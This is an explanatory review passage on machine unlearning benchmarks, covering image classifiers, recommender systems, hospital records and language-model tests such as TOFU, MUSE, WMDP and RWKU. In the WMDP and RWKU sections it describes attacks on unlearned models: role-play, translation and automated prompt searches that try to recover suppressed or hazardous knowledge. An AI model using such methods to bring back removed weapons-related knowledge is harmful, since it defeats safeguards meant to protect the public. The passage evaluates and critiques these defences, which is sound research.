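If networks classify an ordinary picture of a cat correctly 99% of the time after training on it and 97% of the time when it is left out of training, the picture's score is 0.02. A picture with the wrong label might score 0.9, because a network can give that label only by memorising it.

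They made three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each, with low, medium and high memorisation scores, and judged methods by how closely the unlearned network's accuracy matched the retrained one's. For the low-score set, leaving the original model unchanged was among the best options. Fine-tuning was best for the medium-score set and SalUn for the high-score set. Most methods did worse as memorisation rose, but SalUn and random relabelling did better. These two lower accuracy on the forget set the most, which matches retraining only when the retrained network would get the pictures wrong. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, NegGrad+ was best for all three sets.

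"Hard" therefore has nearly opposite meanings in these two studies. Networks retrained without the worst-case pictures in *Challenging Forgets* classify them all correctly, so those pictures would have low memorisation scores and belong in the other study's easiest group. Researchers who describe a benchmark's examples as hard need to state which meaning they intend.

Zhao and colleagues used their results to design RUM, the framework that the later vision-transformer benchmark adopted. On a mixed forget set from CIFAR-10, fine-tuning was the best single method, scoring 0.85 out of 1. Splitting the set into three parts by memorisation, then applying no unlearning, fine-tuning and SalUn to them in turn, raised the score to 0.97. Part of this gain comes from hindsight, because the researchers had already seen which method worked best on forget sets drawn from the same data. Splitting the set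 by the network's confidence instead, which takes less computation, gave similar gains.

The second source of difficulty they studied is entanglement, or how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the network's features. They measured it by dividing the spread within each set by the distance between the sets' averages. Every method did worse when the sets were more entangled. The relabelling methods declined most, probably because forcing a wrong label on one picture also changes the network's outputs for similar pictures in the retain set.

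Entangled forget sets may also differ from others in other ways, so this doesn't show that entanglement is the cause. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and algorithm fixed and varied entanglement in the model itself. Entanglement still increased the damage. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators, where erasing "horse" spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras.

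Which data are hardest to unlearn also depends on the algorithm. In tests on language models, *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that the facts most strongly connected to others were the least likely to survive a form of gradient ascent but the most likely to survive a method developed to make a model forget Harry Potter.

### Repeated deletion

Most comparisons test only one deletion. A company receives deletion requests over time, and if it destroys the original model after the first request, it has to handle the next one with a model that has already been through unlearning. Small losses then accumulate. An algorithm that reduces accuracy by 1% of its current value each time would leave about two-thirds of the original accuracy after 40 rounds.

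Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, tested repeated deletion with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deleting another 1% of the training data in each of about 40 rounds. With Bad Teacher, test accuracy soon fell to the level of random guessing. Other algorithms maintained test accuracy, and a few improved it. But Grimes and colleagues reported only test accuracy for this preliminary experiment, and an algorithm that did nothing would also have maintained it. The results therefore show which methods damage a model, but not which ones continue to forget the deleted data in later rounds.

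In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues split a forget set of 3,000 pictures at random into three parts and unlearned them one after another. Two of the strongest methods did worse this way than when they unlearned all the pictures at once. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ scored 0.63 instead of 0.80, and fine-tuning scored 0.71 instead of 0.85. SalUn's score hardly changed.

#### ERASE

*ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) is a benchmark for repeated deletion in recommender systems, which suggest products or music based on people's past behaviour. Team leaders at European companies told the researchers that deletion requests currently take effect only when a model is next retrained, which happens weekly or monthly and can take up to a day. Unlearning would be most useful for small requests between retrainings.

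ERASE covers nine datasets, nine models and seven algorithms, in two scenarios. In the first, individual users ask the system to forget sensitive purchases, such as alcohol bought by someone with an addiction. Each request covers one user, and the requests together cover 0.01% of the data. In the second, spammers have added fake activity equal to 1% of the training data, and the operator removes it in batches of 256 spam accounts.

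The table shows results after the deletions for the best original model on each dataset. SCIF is an algorithm for recommender systems that resembles a Newton step on selected weights. The other three come from the NeurIPS competition. The spam columns give the percentage difference in ranking quality from a retrained model. For sensitive items, −45 means the share of requesting users who still had such an item in their top 20 suggestions was 45 points higher than after retraining.

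| Algorithm | Spam, music posts | Spam, shop clicks | Spam, retail baskets | Sensitive, groceries | Sensitive, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF | −4.6 | 0.0 | +5.1 | −45.0 | −5.2 |
| Fanchuan | −17.0 | −22.8 | +9.9 | −37.0 | −19.3 |
| Kookmin | −34.7 | −20.5 | +4.9 | −37.4 | +5.2 |
| Seif | −23.3 | −99.9 | +2.7 | −22.7 | −2.3 |

On most datasets, at least one of the seven algorithms matched retraining, but which one varied. SCIF was the most consistent, although it failed on the grocery dataset. The competition entries often got worse as deletion requests accumulated, especially on recurrent and attention-based models. Seif's entry left the model trained on shop clicks nearly useless, even though Lubitzsch and colleagues had done some of their tuning on that dataset.

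ERASE doesn't test whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one. An algorithm gets a better score if it hides a larger number of sensitive items than retraining would. A person with an addiction may want this, but the algorithm could just be suppressing outputs. The researchers also acknowledge that a spam score can be high while the model retains information from the fake activity, because the repair phase may just give an undertrained model more training.

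The target for practical use was unlearning at least 1,000 times faster than retraining and within 1% of its effectiveness. Most of the algorithms missed the target for speed, effectiveness or both.

### Other kinds of data

MU-Bench (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) extends testing to several kinds of data and task, including classifying speech and video and extracting relationships from biomedical text. It provides the trained models and the lists of examples to delete, so researchers can start from the same point.

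In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) test unlearning on hospital records from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised patients. A language model uses the notes available at admission to predict which of ten common diagnoses a patient has, and a patient can have several. One type of forget set consists of random records, and another contains 3% to 5% of the training data. In a third, half of the records resemble those of retained patients, for example in demographics or admission patterns.

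The next table shows results for deleting 128 records of this third type from BioLinkBERT, a biomedical language model. F1 combines missed diagnoses and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. The attack score is 0 when the attacker does no better than chance and 1 when the attacker is always right.

| Model | Test F1 | Forget-set F1 | Retain-set F1 | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
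| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that SCRUB offers the best balance between usefulness and privacy. SCRUB kept the model useful, including after large deletions. But the model's F1 on the forget set was slightly higher than before unlearning, so there is little sign that it forgot the patients.

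The attack is too weak to settle the matter. A score of 0.04 means the attacker was right only 52% of the time even against the original model, so unlearning had almost no room to improve the score. A stronger per-example attack might reveal more. The main results also can't isolate the effect of patient similarity, because they compare 128 records from similar patients with only 64 random ones.

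### How many models a comparison needs

The experiment in *SUPREME* is fairly small, with two networks, ten seeds and six forget sets (five celebrities and one random sample). Its pipeline requires the following models, if both types of deletion share the same originals:

| Type of model | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 networks × 10 seeds | 20 |
| Retrained | 2 networks × 10 seeds × 6 forget sets | 120 |
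| Unlearned, one celebrity | 2 networks × 10 seeds × 5 forget sets × 6 methods | 600 |
| Unlearned, random sample | 2 networks × 10 seeds × 5 methods | 100 |

That is 140 full training runs and 700 unlearning runs, before any tuning. Giving each method the 300 trials that Cadet and colleagues used, for each network and type of deletion, would add 6,600 unlearning runs. If one unlearning run takes 5% as long as training, the tuning takes as long as 330 full training runs, more than twice the time needed to train all the original and retrained models. The competition's less compute-intensive sampling setups reuse trained models, but they don't reduce the time spent on tuning.

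Using fewer seeds to save compute is risky. On the random photographs, the gap between random relabelling and retraining averaged −49 points, with a standard deviation of 34 points across seeds. The average of ten seeds therefore has a standard error of about 11 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 290 seeds. The forget set contained only about 18 photographs, so each counted for more than 5 points. A larger forget set would probably reduce the noise with less compute than hundreds of extra seeds.

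SUPREME's software can spread training, unlearning and evaluation over several GPUs, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Andreou and colleagues checked that evaluation gave the same results on one GPU as on several. They ran the published experiment on a single GPU to match earlier code, so it doesn't show how much time using several would save.

Sharing trained models reduces the total computation needed. Lubitzsch and colleagues used more than 13,000 GPU hours to produce 150 original, 150 retrained and 769 unlearned models. They released all the models, so anyone testing a new algorithm needs to run only the unlearning. For privacy tests, Grimes and colleagues propose a weaker version of the LiRA attack that needs one unlearning run instead of millions.

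### Tuning against the retrained model

Many researchers, including Cadet and colleagues, choose the settings that bring the unlearned model closest to a retrained one, but a company handling a real request would not have a retrained model to compare against.

Tuning hyperparameters with retrained models is still defensible in research, because evaluators need those models for scoring anyway and giving every method the same search prevents a new algorithm from winning only because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Fixed settings also bias comparisons, as the competition entries' poor results in MUBox suggest. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks of image-and-text models for using one set of hyperparameters for everything.

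But tuning against a retrained model favours methods that are sensitive to their settings. If one algorithm works only at a particular learning rate and another works at almost any, tuning can make them look equally good. A company without a retrained model to tune against would probably do much better with the second. Sensitive methods gain even more if researchers tune and test on the same forget set, since the settings may then suit only those examples.

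Grimes and colleagues tuned without a retrained model, running 100 trials per algorithm to find high validation accuracy and a membership attack that was right half the time. An operator could also aim for the same accuracy on the forget set as on unseen data. This works well for a random tenth of CIFAR-100, where the retrained network in *Challenging Forgets* scored 74.9% on the forget set and 74.5% on the test set. For the worst-case tenth, it scored 99.9% and 75.4%, so an operator who aimed for test accuracy would make the model misclassify about a quarter of the deleted pictures, even though the retrained network classifies almost all of them correctly.

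A fairer procedure is to tune on practice deletions. The operator picks some examples that nobody has asked to delete, retrains once without them, and uses the retrained model to choose the settings, which then stay fixed for real requests. A benchmark can copy this by testing on forget sets not used for tuning. But the practice examples need to resemble the real requests. Settings chosen on random pictures may fail if most requests come from people with unusual, highly memorised data.

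## What the language-model benchmarks measure

A tester can check unlearning on an image classifier by retraining the classifier without the deleted data. But a large language model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and retraining one to check a single deletion would take far more compute than unlearning could save.

Most benchmarks avoid this problem by fine-tuning a finished model on a small dataset of their own and treating only that dataset as the training data. The "retrained" model is the same starting model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. This works only if the starting model has never seen the forget set.

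Unlike photographs, facts also repeat across documents. Thousands of documents mention that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, so a developer could delete one, retrain perfectly and get a model that can still state the fact. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) compare finding every source of a fact to searching for a needle in a haystack.

An unlearning request may not name any documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a developer told to make a model forget bomb-making should remove only step-by-step instructions or much of ordinary chemistry as well. Similarly, if a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether its output may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. The training data doesn't settle such questions, so somebody has to decide what the request covers.

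### The methods compared

Gradient difference, the language-model counterpart of NegGrad+, minimises

$$-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$$

The first term has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent keeps applying full-strength updates to answers the model has already forgotten. When they tested gradient ascent alone, forgetting quality improved briefly, then collapsed along with utility, and the model produced gibberish.

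Their alternative, NPO, adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one with no preferred partner. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability in the original model, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

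This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.67 when the answer is a thousand times less likely than at the start. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the weight is only 0.02 and the push has almost stopped. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers usually add the retain-set loss to NPO as well.

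Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found a weakness in the comparison with the original model. Every answer starts with a ratio of 1 and so with the same weight, whether the model had memorised it thoroughly or barely knew it. NPO can therefore waste effort on answers that were nearly gone already. Their version, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives its loss as

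$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\,\overline{\log \pi_\theta}(y|x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the bar means an average over the answer's tokens, and $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin. The weight now depends on how well the model knows the answer at that moment. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, it is 0.95 for an answer whose tokens have an average probability of 90%, and 0.18 for one at 10%.

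RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to remove hazardous knowledge. They pick one layer and a random direction $u$, which stays fixed. With $h(t)$ for the layer's activations on token $t$ and $h_0(t)$ for the original model's, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(t)-c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(t)-h_0(t)\|^2$$

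The first term of RMU's loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector, which later layers can't use. The second keeps activations on harmless text as they were. RMU changes only three layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds on RMU but argues that it disturbs all features alike, including those shared with harmless knowledge.

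### TOFU

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented data so that no model could have been trained on it before. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In a trial version, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title, so the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other details in advance.

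They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on all 200 authors. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. The reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. Checking whether the model still gives that sentence word for word would be a poor test, because it may have lost the wording and kept the fact. Maini and colleagues therefore compare a paraphrase of the right answer with five wrong answers in the same style, such as "romance":

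$$R = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

This formula gives the truth ratio, where $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase, $q$ is the question, and the exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the paraphrase has a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers average 0.3, the ratio is 0.5, which means the model favours the true answer. A model that was never trained on information about Carmen Montenegro should have a ratio nearer 1, but not exactly 1, because her name or the wording of the question may make some genres more likely.

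#### Reading the p-value

To measure forgetting, TOFU calculates the truth ratio for every forget-set question with both the unlearned model and the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. It measures the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the two models' shares of questions with a truth ratio below the cut-off. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU reports this p-value as the "forget quality", so higher is better, whereas scientific papers usually treat a low p-value as the desired result.

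The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. These figures come from the standard formulas for the test:

| Authors to forget | Questions | p-value if the largest gap is 15 points | Gap needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.77 | 33 points |
| 10 | 200 | 0.02 | 14 points |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0002 | 10 points |

The same mismatch passes the test easily when the forget set covers two authors and fails badly when it covers 20, so scores from forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable. A p-value of 0.77 means only that the test found no clear difference, not that there is a 77% chance the model has forgotten. With 40 questions, the test would miss quite a large difference.

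The test also pools the questions, so an unlearned model could forget one author too thoroughly and another hardly at all, and still have about the right overall distribution of ratios. The competition organisers avoided this by comparing hundreds of models on each photograph. Maini and colleagues considered doing the same for language models but decided it would take too much compute.

#### Results

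None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama-2 got a p-value above 0.01 when the model had to forget two authors. With 40 questions, a p-value that low requires a gap of more than a third, so the methods did not come close to succeeding. Some models reached high p-values with larger forget sets, but by then they were useless. For example, when asked about one author's plans, a model wrote a few sensible words and then repeated the word "running".

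Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each on retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single very low score sharply reduces the harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of only 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half or more of the TOFU data, whereas earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth. Fan and colleagues then got better forget quality with SimNPO when forgetting ten authors, mainly because it did better on the answers the original model had memorised most strongly.

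### MUSE

TOFU's answers are single sentences about fictional people. To test something closer to a copyright claim, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books in *MUSE*. They chose starting models that had not been trained on either, then fine-tuned one version on all the data and another on only the retain set. For the books, the retain set is a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia, because a publisher may want the text removed but not the model's knowledge that the story exists.

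MUSE evaluates unlearning on six criteria. Three cover what the person who wants the data removed would expect, and the other three cover what the company running the model needs.

1. The model can't continue a passage word for word.
2. It can't answer questions about the content.
3. An attacker can't tell that the text was in the training data.
4. It still answers questions about the retain set.
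5. The method copes with larger forget sets.
6. It copes with one request after another.

A typical question is what position the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed to, and the correct answer is treasurer of the Scottish National Party. Lee and colleagues score answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

Criterion 3 uses a membership inference attack based on the least likely tokens in each text. The attacker tries to separate the forget set from similar texts that the model never saw. AUC summarises the attacker's success over all possible thresholds, and 0.5 is chance. The measure is

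$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{unlearned})-\text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}$$

In this convention, an AUC near 0 means the forget set is unusually familiar to the model, and an AUC near 1 means it is unusually unfamiliar. Suppose the retrained model's AUC is 0.48. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.02 scores −96% because it has deleted too little, and one with an AUC of 0.99 scores +106% because it has deleted too much. Dividing by the retrained model's result matters because the two sets of texts may differ slightly anyway. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47 rather than 0.5.

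The table shows their results on the news articles. The first, second and fourth scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
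| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO held close to the original | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

NPO with retain-set training almost stopped the model from reciting the articles, but the model could still answer most of the questions about them that it could answer before. A copyright owner who tested only for copied text would have missed this remaining knowledge. Gradient ascent has the best privacy score in the table, but only because the model no longer produces anything useful about any text.

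The retrained model scores 33 on knowledge of articles it has never seen, because a sensible guess shares some words with the correct answer. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count lower scores as better on the first two criteria, so a model that scores 0 passes even though it is 33 points away from the retrained model. Only the privacy measure penalises a model for overshooting the retrained model's result.

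The algorithms also did poorly on the last two criteria. Utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and it also fell with each of four successive unlearning requests.

### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry relevant to weapons and attacks. The Center for AI Safety's release post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, calls the unlearning method CUT and gives an older count of 4,157, which some later papers still quote.

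Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers left out anything they considered dangerous to publish and covered related knowledge instead, such as the background somebody would need first. Each question has four options and might ask what a well-known tool for testing network security is used for. Li and colleagues reason that a model that lacks this knowledge probably can't help with the dangerous steps either. They don't claim that a model that has it can help, since the model may still be unable to put the facts together.

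There is no retrained model to compare against, so a method succeeds if accuracy on the questions falls towards 25%, the level expected from guessing, while scores on general tests stay close to where they were. The questions are not available during unlearning. The training material is related scientific papers and computer code, and the unlearning has to generalise from those to the whole subject.

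| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn the chemistry questions, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model. The overall score on MMLU, a broad exam, dropped slightly, but scores on its virology and computer security sections fell greatly. Scores on college biology and computer science changed little.

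Under retrain equivalence, a score of 25% might well be the wrong target. A model trained without the hazardous papers would still learn general biology and could work out some of the answers, though nobody knows what it would score.

### RWKU

Maini and colleagues argued that most people who ask to be forgotten will be private individuals who appear in a handful of documents, and that forgetting a president or a pop star makes little sense. Jin and colleagues instead chose 200 of the most famous people in the world, because every model already contains knowledge about them, so nobody has to add it first.

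The unlearning method receives only a person's name and a short description. Jin and colleagues supply no forget set, partly because handing over sensitive texts for deletion would spread them further. In their experiments, the original model generates text about the person from what it has learned, and the method then unlearns that text. This worked better than using the person's Wikipedia page, perhaps because the page contains much that the model never learned.

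When the target is Stephen King, the model should no longer be able to identify who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to identify who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about facts the model should forget and 11,379 about related facts it should retain. More than half of the questions about facts to forget are attacks, which use another language, assign the model a role, offer multiple choices or reverse the question so that the person's name is the answer.

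These results are for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Each score measures overlap with the right answer, so lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct question | Attack | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Training to say "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
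| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |

The method with the best forgetting scores only adds an instruction to the prompt. It changes no weights, so removing the instruction restores the original model. Training the model to say that it doesn't know looks effective on direct questions, but it still completes sentences about the person almost as well as before. Both are clear cases of output suppression, and a benchmark with only direct questions would have rated both highly.

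RWKU also includes membership attacks, but without a retrained model there is no correct value to compare their results with. Jin and colleagues treat a higher loss on texts about the person as better. One version of gradient ascent raised this loss to seven times its original level, more than twice the level it reached on unrelated texts. This counts as a success in RWKU but would probably count as overshooting in MUSE.

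### SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval is a yearly set of competitions for language software. For its 2025 competition on unlearning, *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) used data from their own benchmark, *LUME*. It has 393 invented short stories, 405 invented biographies with false phone numbers and addresses, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. They trained two versions of OLMo, an open model, to memorise all of it, and put half in the forget set. A typical question is when John Smith was born.

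Teams sent in code, as in the 2023 competition. The organisers ran it on data the teams had never seen, because a team that had the retain set could have trained a fresh model on it and submitted that. The final score is the average of three numbers:

- a harmonic mean of 12 measures of reciting and answering, on both the forget set and the retain set
- $1-2\,|\text{AUC}-0.5|$ for a membership attack
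- accuracy on MMLU.

The target for the second number is 0.5, regardless of what a retrained model would score. The right reference for the real biographies is hard to determine because OLMo's original training data included them, so even a model fine-tuned without them would still have been trained on them.

More than 100 submissions came from 24 teams. These did best on the larger model, with 7 billion weights:

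| Team | Reciting and answering | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |

ZJUKLAB scored higher than the winner, AILS-NTUA, on two of the three measures. But its membership score of 0.048 means an AUC of either 0.024 or 0.976, so an attacker could separate the deleted biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly. The score doesn't show whether the model forgot too little or too much. AILS-NTUA's AUC was within 0.08 of chance.

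The winning team used a form of gradient difference. It trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and mixed small portions of the forget set with a much larger share of retained text. Another team, SHA256, would have won with a score of 0.711, but its model's MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275, below the organisers' minimum of 0.371. The organisers had set this minimum to exclude methods such as plain gradient ascent, which can score well on forgetting by destroying the model's general abilities.

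### Which tests use a retrained model

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Retrained model? | Compared with it | Judged by whether answers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Yes | Truth ratios | – |
| MUSE | News articles or Harry Potter | Yes | Privacy leakage | Recall and knowledge, where lower is better |
| WMDP | Hazardous subjects | No | – | Multiple-choice accuracy |
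| RWKU | A famous person | No | – | All questions and attacks |
| SemEval-2025 Task 4 | Stories and biographies | No | – | Recall and knowledge (membership aims at 0.5) |

The table describes the benchmarks as originally designed. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU's questions without the retrained model, and count a model as having forgotten once it stops giving the right answers. A reader therefore has to check which measure a TOFU result uses.

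### Should all of this be called unlearning?

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yoon and colleagues argued that "machine unlearning" should refer only to removing a precisely specified set of training data, with success judged against a model retrained without that data. In their view, gradient ascent and NPO suppress certain outputs, RMU scrambles internal representations, and training a model to say that it doesn't know is a kind of refusal. They consider all of these methods useful, but think that calling them unlearning overstates what they do.

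A company might train a model on another company's mathematical reasoning data without permission, then have to make the model unlearn it. If the model refuses every question in that dataset, it gets a perfect score on a test of whether it has stopped answering them. But the data may also have made the model better at mathematics in general, which is the benefit the company took. A model retrained without the data wouldn't have that improvement, so testers have to compare the two models on new mathematical problems to detect it.

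Yoon and colleagues' classification by method is less convincing than their definition. On image classifiers, random relabelling and SCRUB also push outputs away from the right answer, and researchers judge them by how closely the result matches retraining. If an NPO model matched the retrained one in every respect, it would meet Yoon and colleagues' definition, whatever method produced it. A result is mere suppression if it fails such a test or if nobody has run one.

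#### The case for targeting the capability

Li and colleagues, who built the safety benchmarks, had argued two years earlier for a different goal, a model that can't help somebody build a weapon. They considered refusal training insufficient because people keep finding prompts that get around refusals, whereas a model can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have. They also wanted methods that use a limited sample of hazardous knowledge to remove the whole field, not just the sample.

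Retraining is a poor standard for this purpose. Suppose a developer deletes 500 papers on a dangerous technique and retrains, but the new model can still work out the technique from textbooks and the remaining papers. The unlearning is exact, but the model is just as dangerous, so an algorithm that matched it perfectly would still fail to achieve the developer's goal. Jin and colleagues raise the more practical objection that if nobody can find all the texts from which a model learned about a person, there is no retain set to retrain on.

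Yoon and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that a retrained model may still produce the fact because it learned it from other sources, and may give false answers where the original model gave true ones. They reply that a developer who still wants the model to withhold the fact is enforcing a policy, and should say so. Where retraining is too expensive, they suggest a substitute such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the data, or a smaller model retrained without the data. They would also settle for qualified terms like "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each came with its own kind of evidence.

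So the two sides disagree less about goals than about what "unlearning" means. For a person who withdraws their data, Yoon and colleagues have the better argument, because that person needs retrain equivalence. Maini and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, when they treated the removal of bad behaviour as a separate problem and left it out of TOFU.

For weapons knowledge, the capability is the right target, but stopping the answers isn't enough. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning over refusal because the knowledge should be gone even if somebody breaks through the safeguards. Multiple-choice accuracy can't establish that, so they looked for further evidence. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of RMU models did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that extract an answer succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger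 model, and failed after 2,500 on the unlearned version. However, they tried only one question from each of two subjects. They still wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes just three layers. Outside audits give more reason to doubt text unlearning in general. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that an attacker can still detect unlearned text with very high confidence.

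How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues proposed RMU mainly for companies that host their own models, where an attacker can only send prompts or use whatever fine-tuning the company offers. Scrambled knowledge that no prompt can reach may be safe enough there. They also suggested giving approved researchers the original model, since a virologist needs much of what RMU removes. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the three altered layers, so it matters much more whether the knowledge was deleted or only hidden.

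## Whether high benchmark scores mean the knowledge is gone

A language model can score well on a forgetting test while still revealing the fact, or because it can no longer write sentences. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found both problems when they trained a small Llama model to forget 20 of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about one author's parents by repeating the word "always", and its probability, ROUGE and truth-ratio scores all fell to zero, which counts as perfect forgetting. After NPO, the model answered a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's books with "She mainly writes in English." This was still correct, but its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the original answer, fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

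They attribute the second case to the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so pushing down one answer raises others, mostly ones that were already likely, such as paraphrases. But a model that had never read about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might also guess English. The example shows that ROUGE can miss a correct answer, but it doesn't prove that this model remembered the fact.

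As early as February 2024, Lynch, Guo and colleagues, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, retested a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. The model did well on the developers' own measure but answered questions on the books roughly as well as the original model.

### Testing the metrics themselves

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines nine unlearning algorithms and 16 metrics in one codebase that runs TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Before this, researchers had used different formulas for NPO on TOFU and MUSE, and had implemented RMU only for WMDP.

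They also carried out a meta-evaluation, which tests a metric on models whose true state of knowledge the tester knows. They used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and the 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors, and trained two pools of 30 models:

- The first pool learned the facts about the 20 authors. Some models read the original questions and answers, some read reworded answers, and some read biographies containing the same facts.
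- The second pool never learned those facts. Some models read only about the other 180 authors, some also read the 400 questions with wrong answers, and some also read biographies of random celebrities.

The variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting only familiar wording or format. Each pool also covers five learning rates and two training lengths.

A metric's faithfulness is the probability that, given one model picked at random from each pool, it gives the higher knowledge score to the model that learned the facts. A perfect metric scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

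#### Relearning and lower precision

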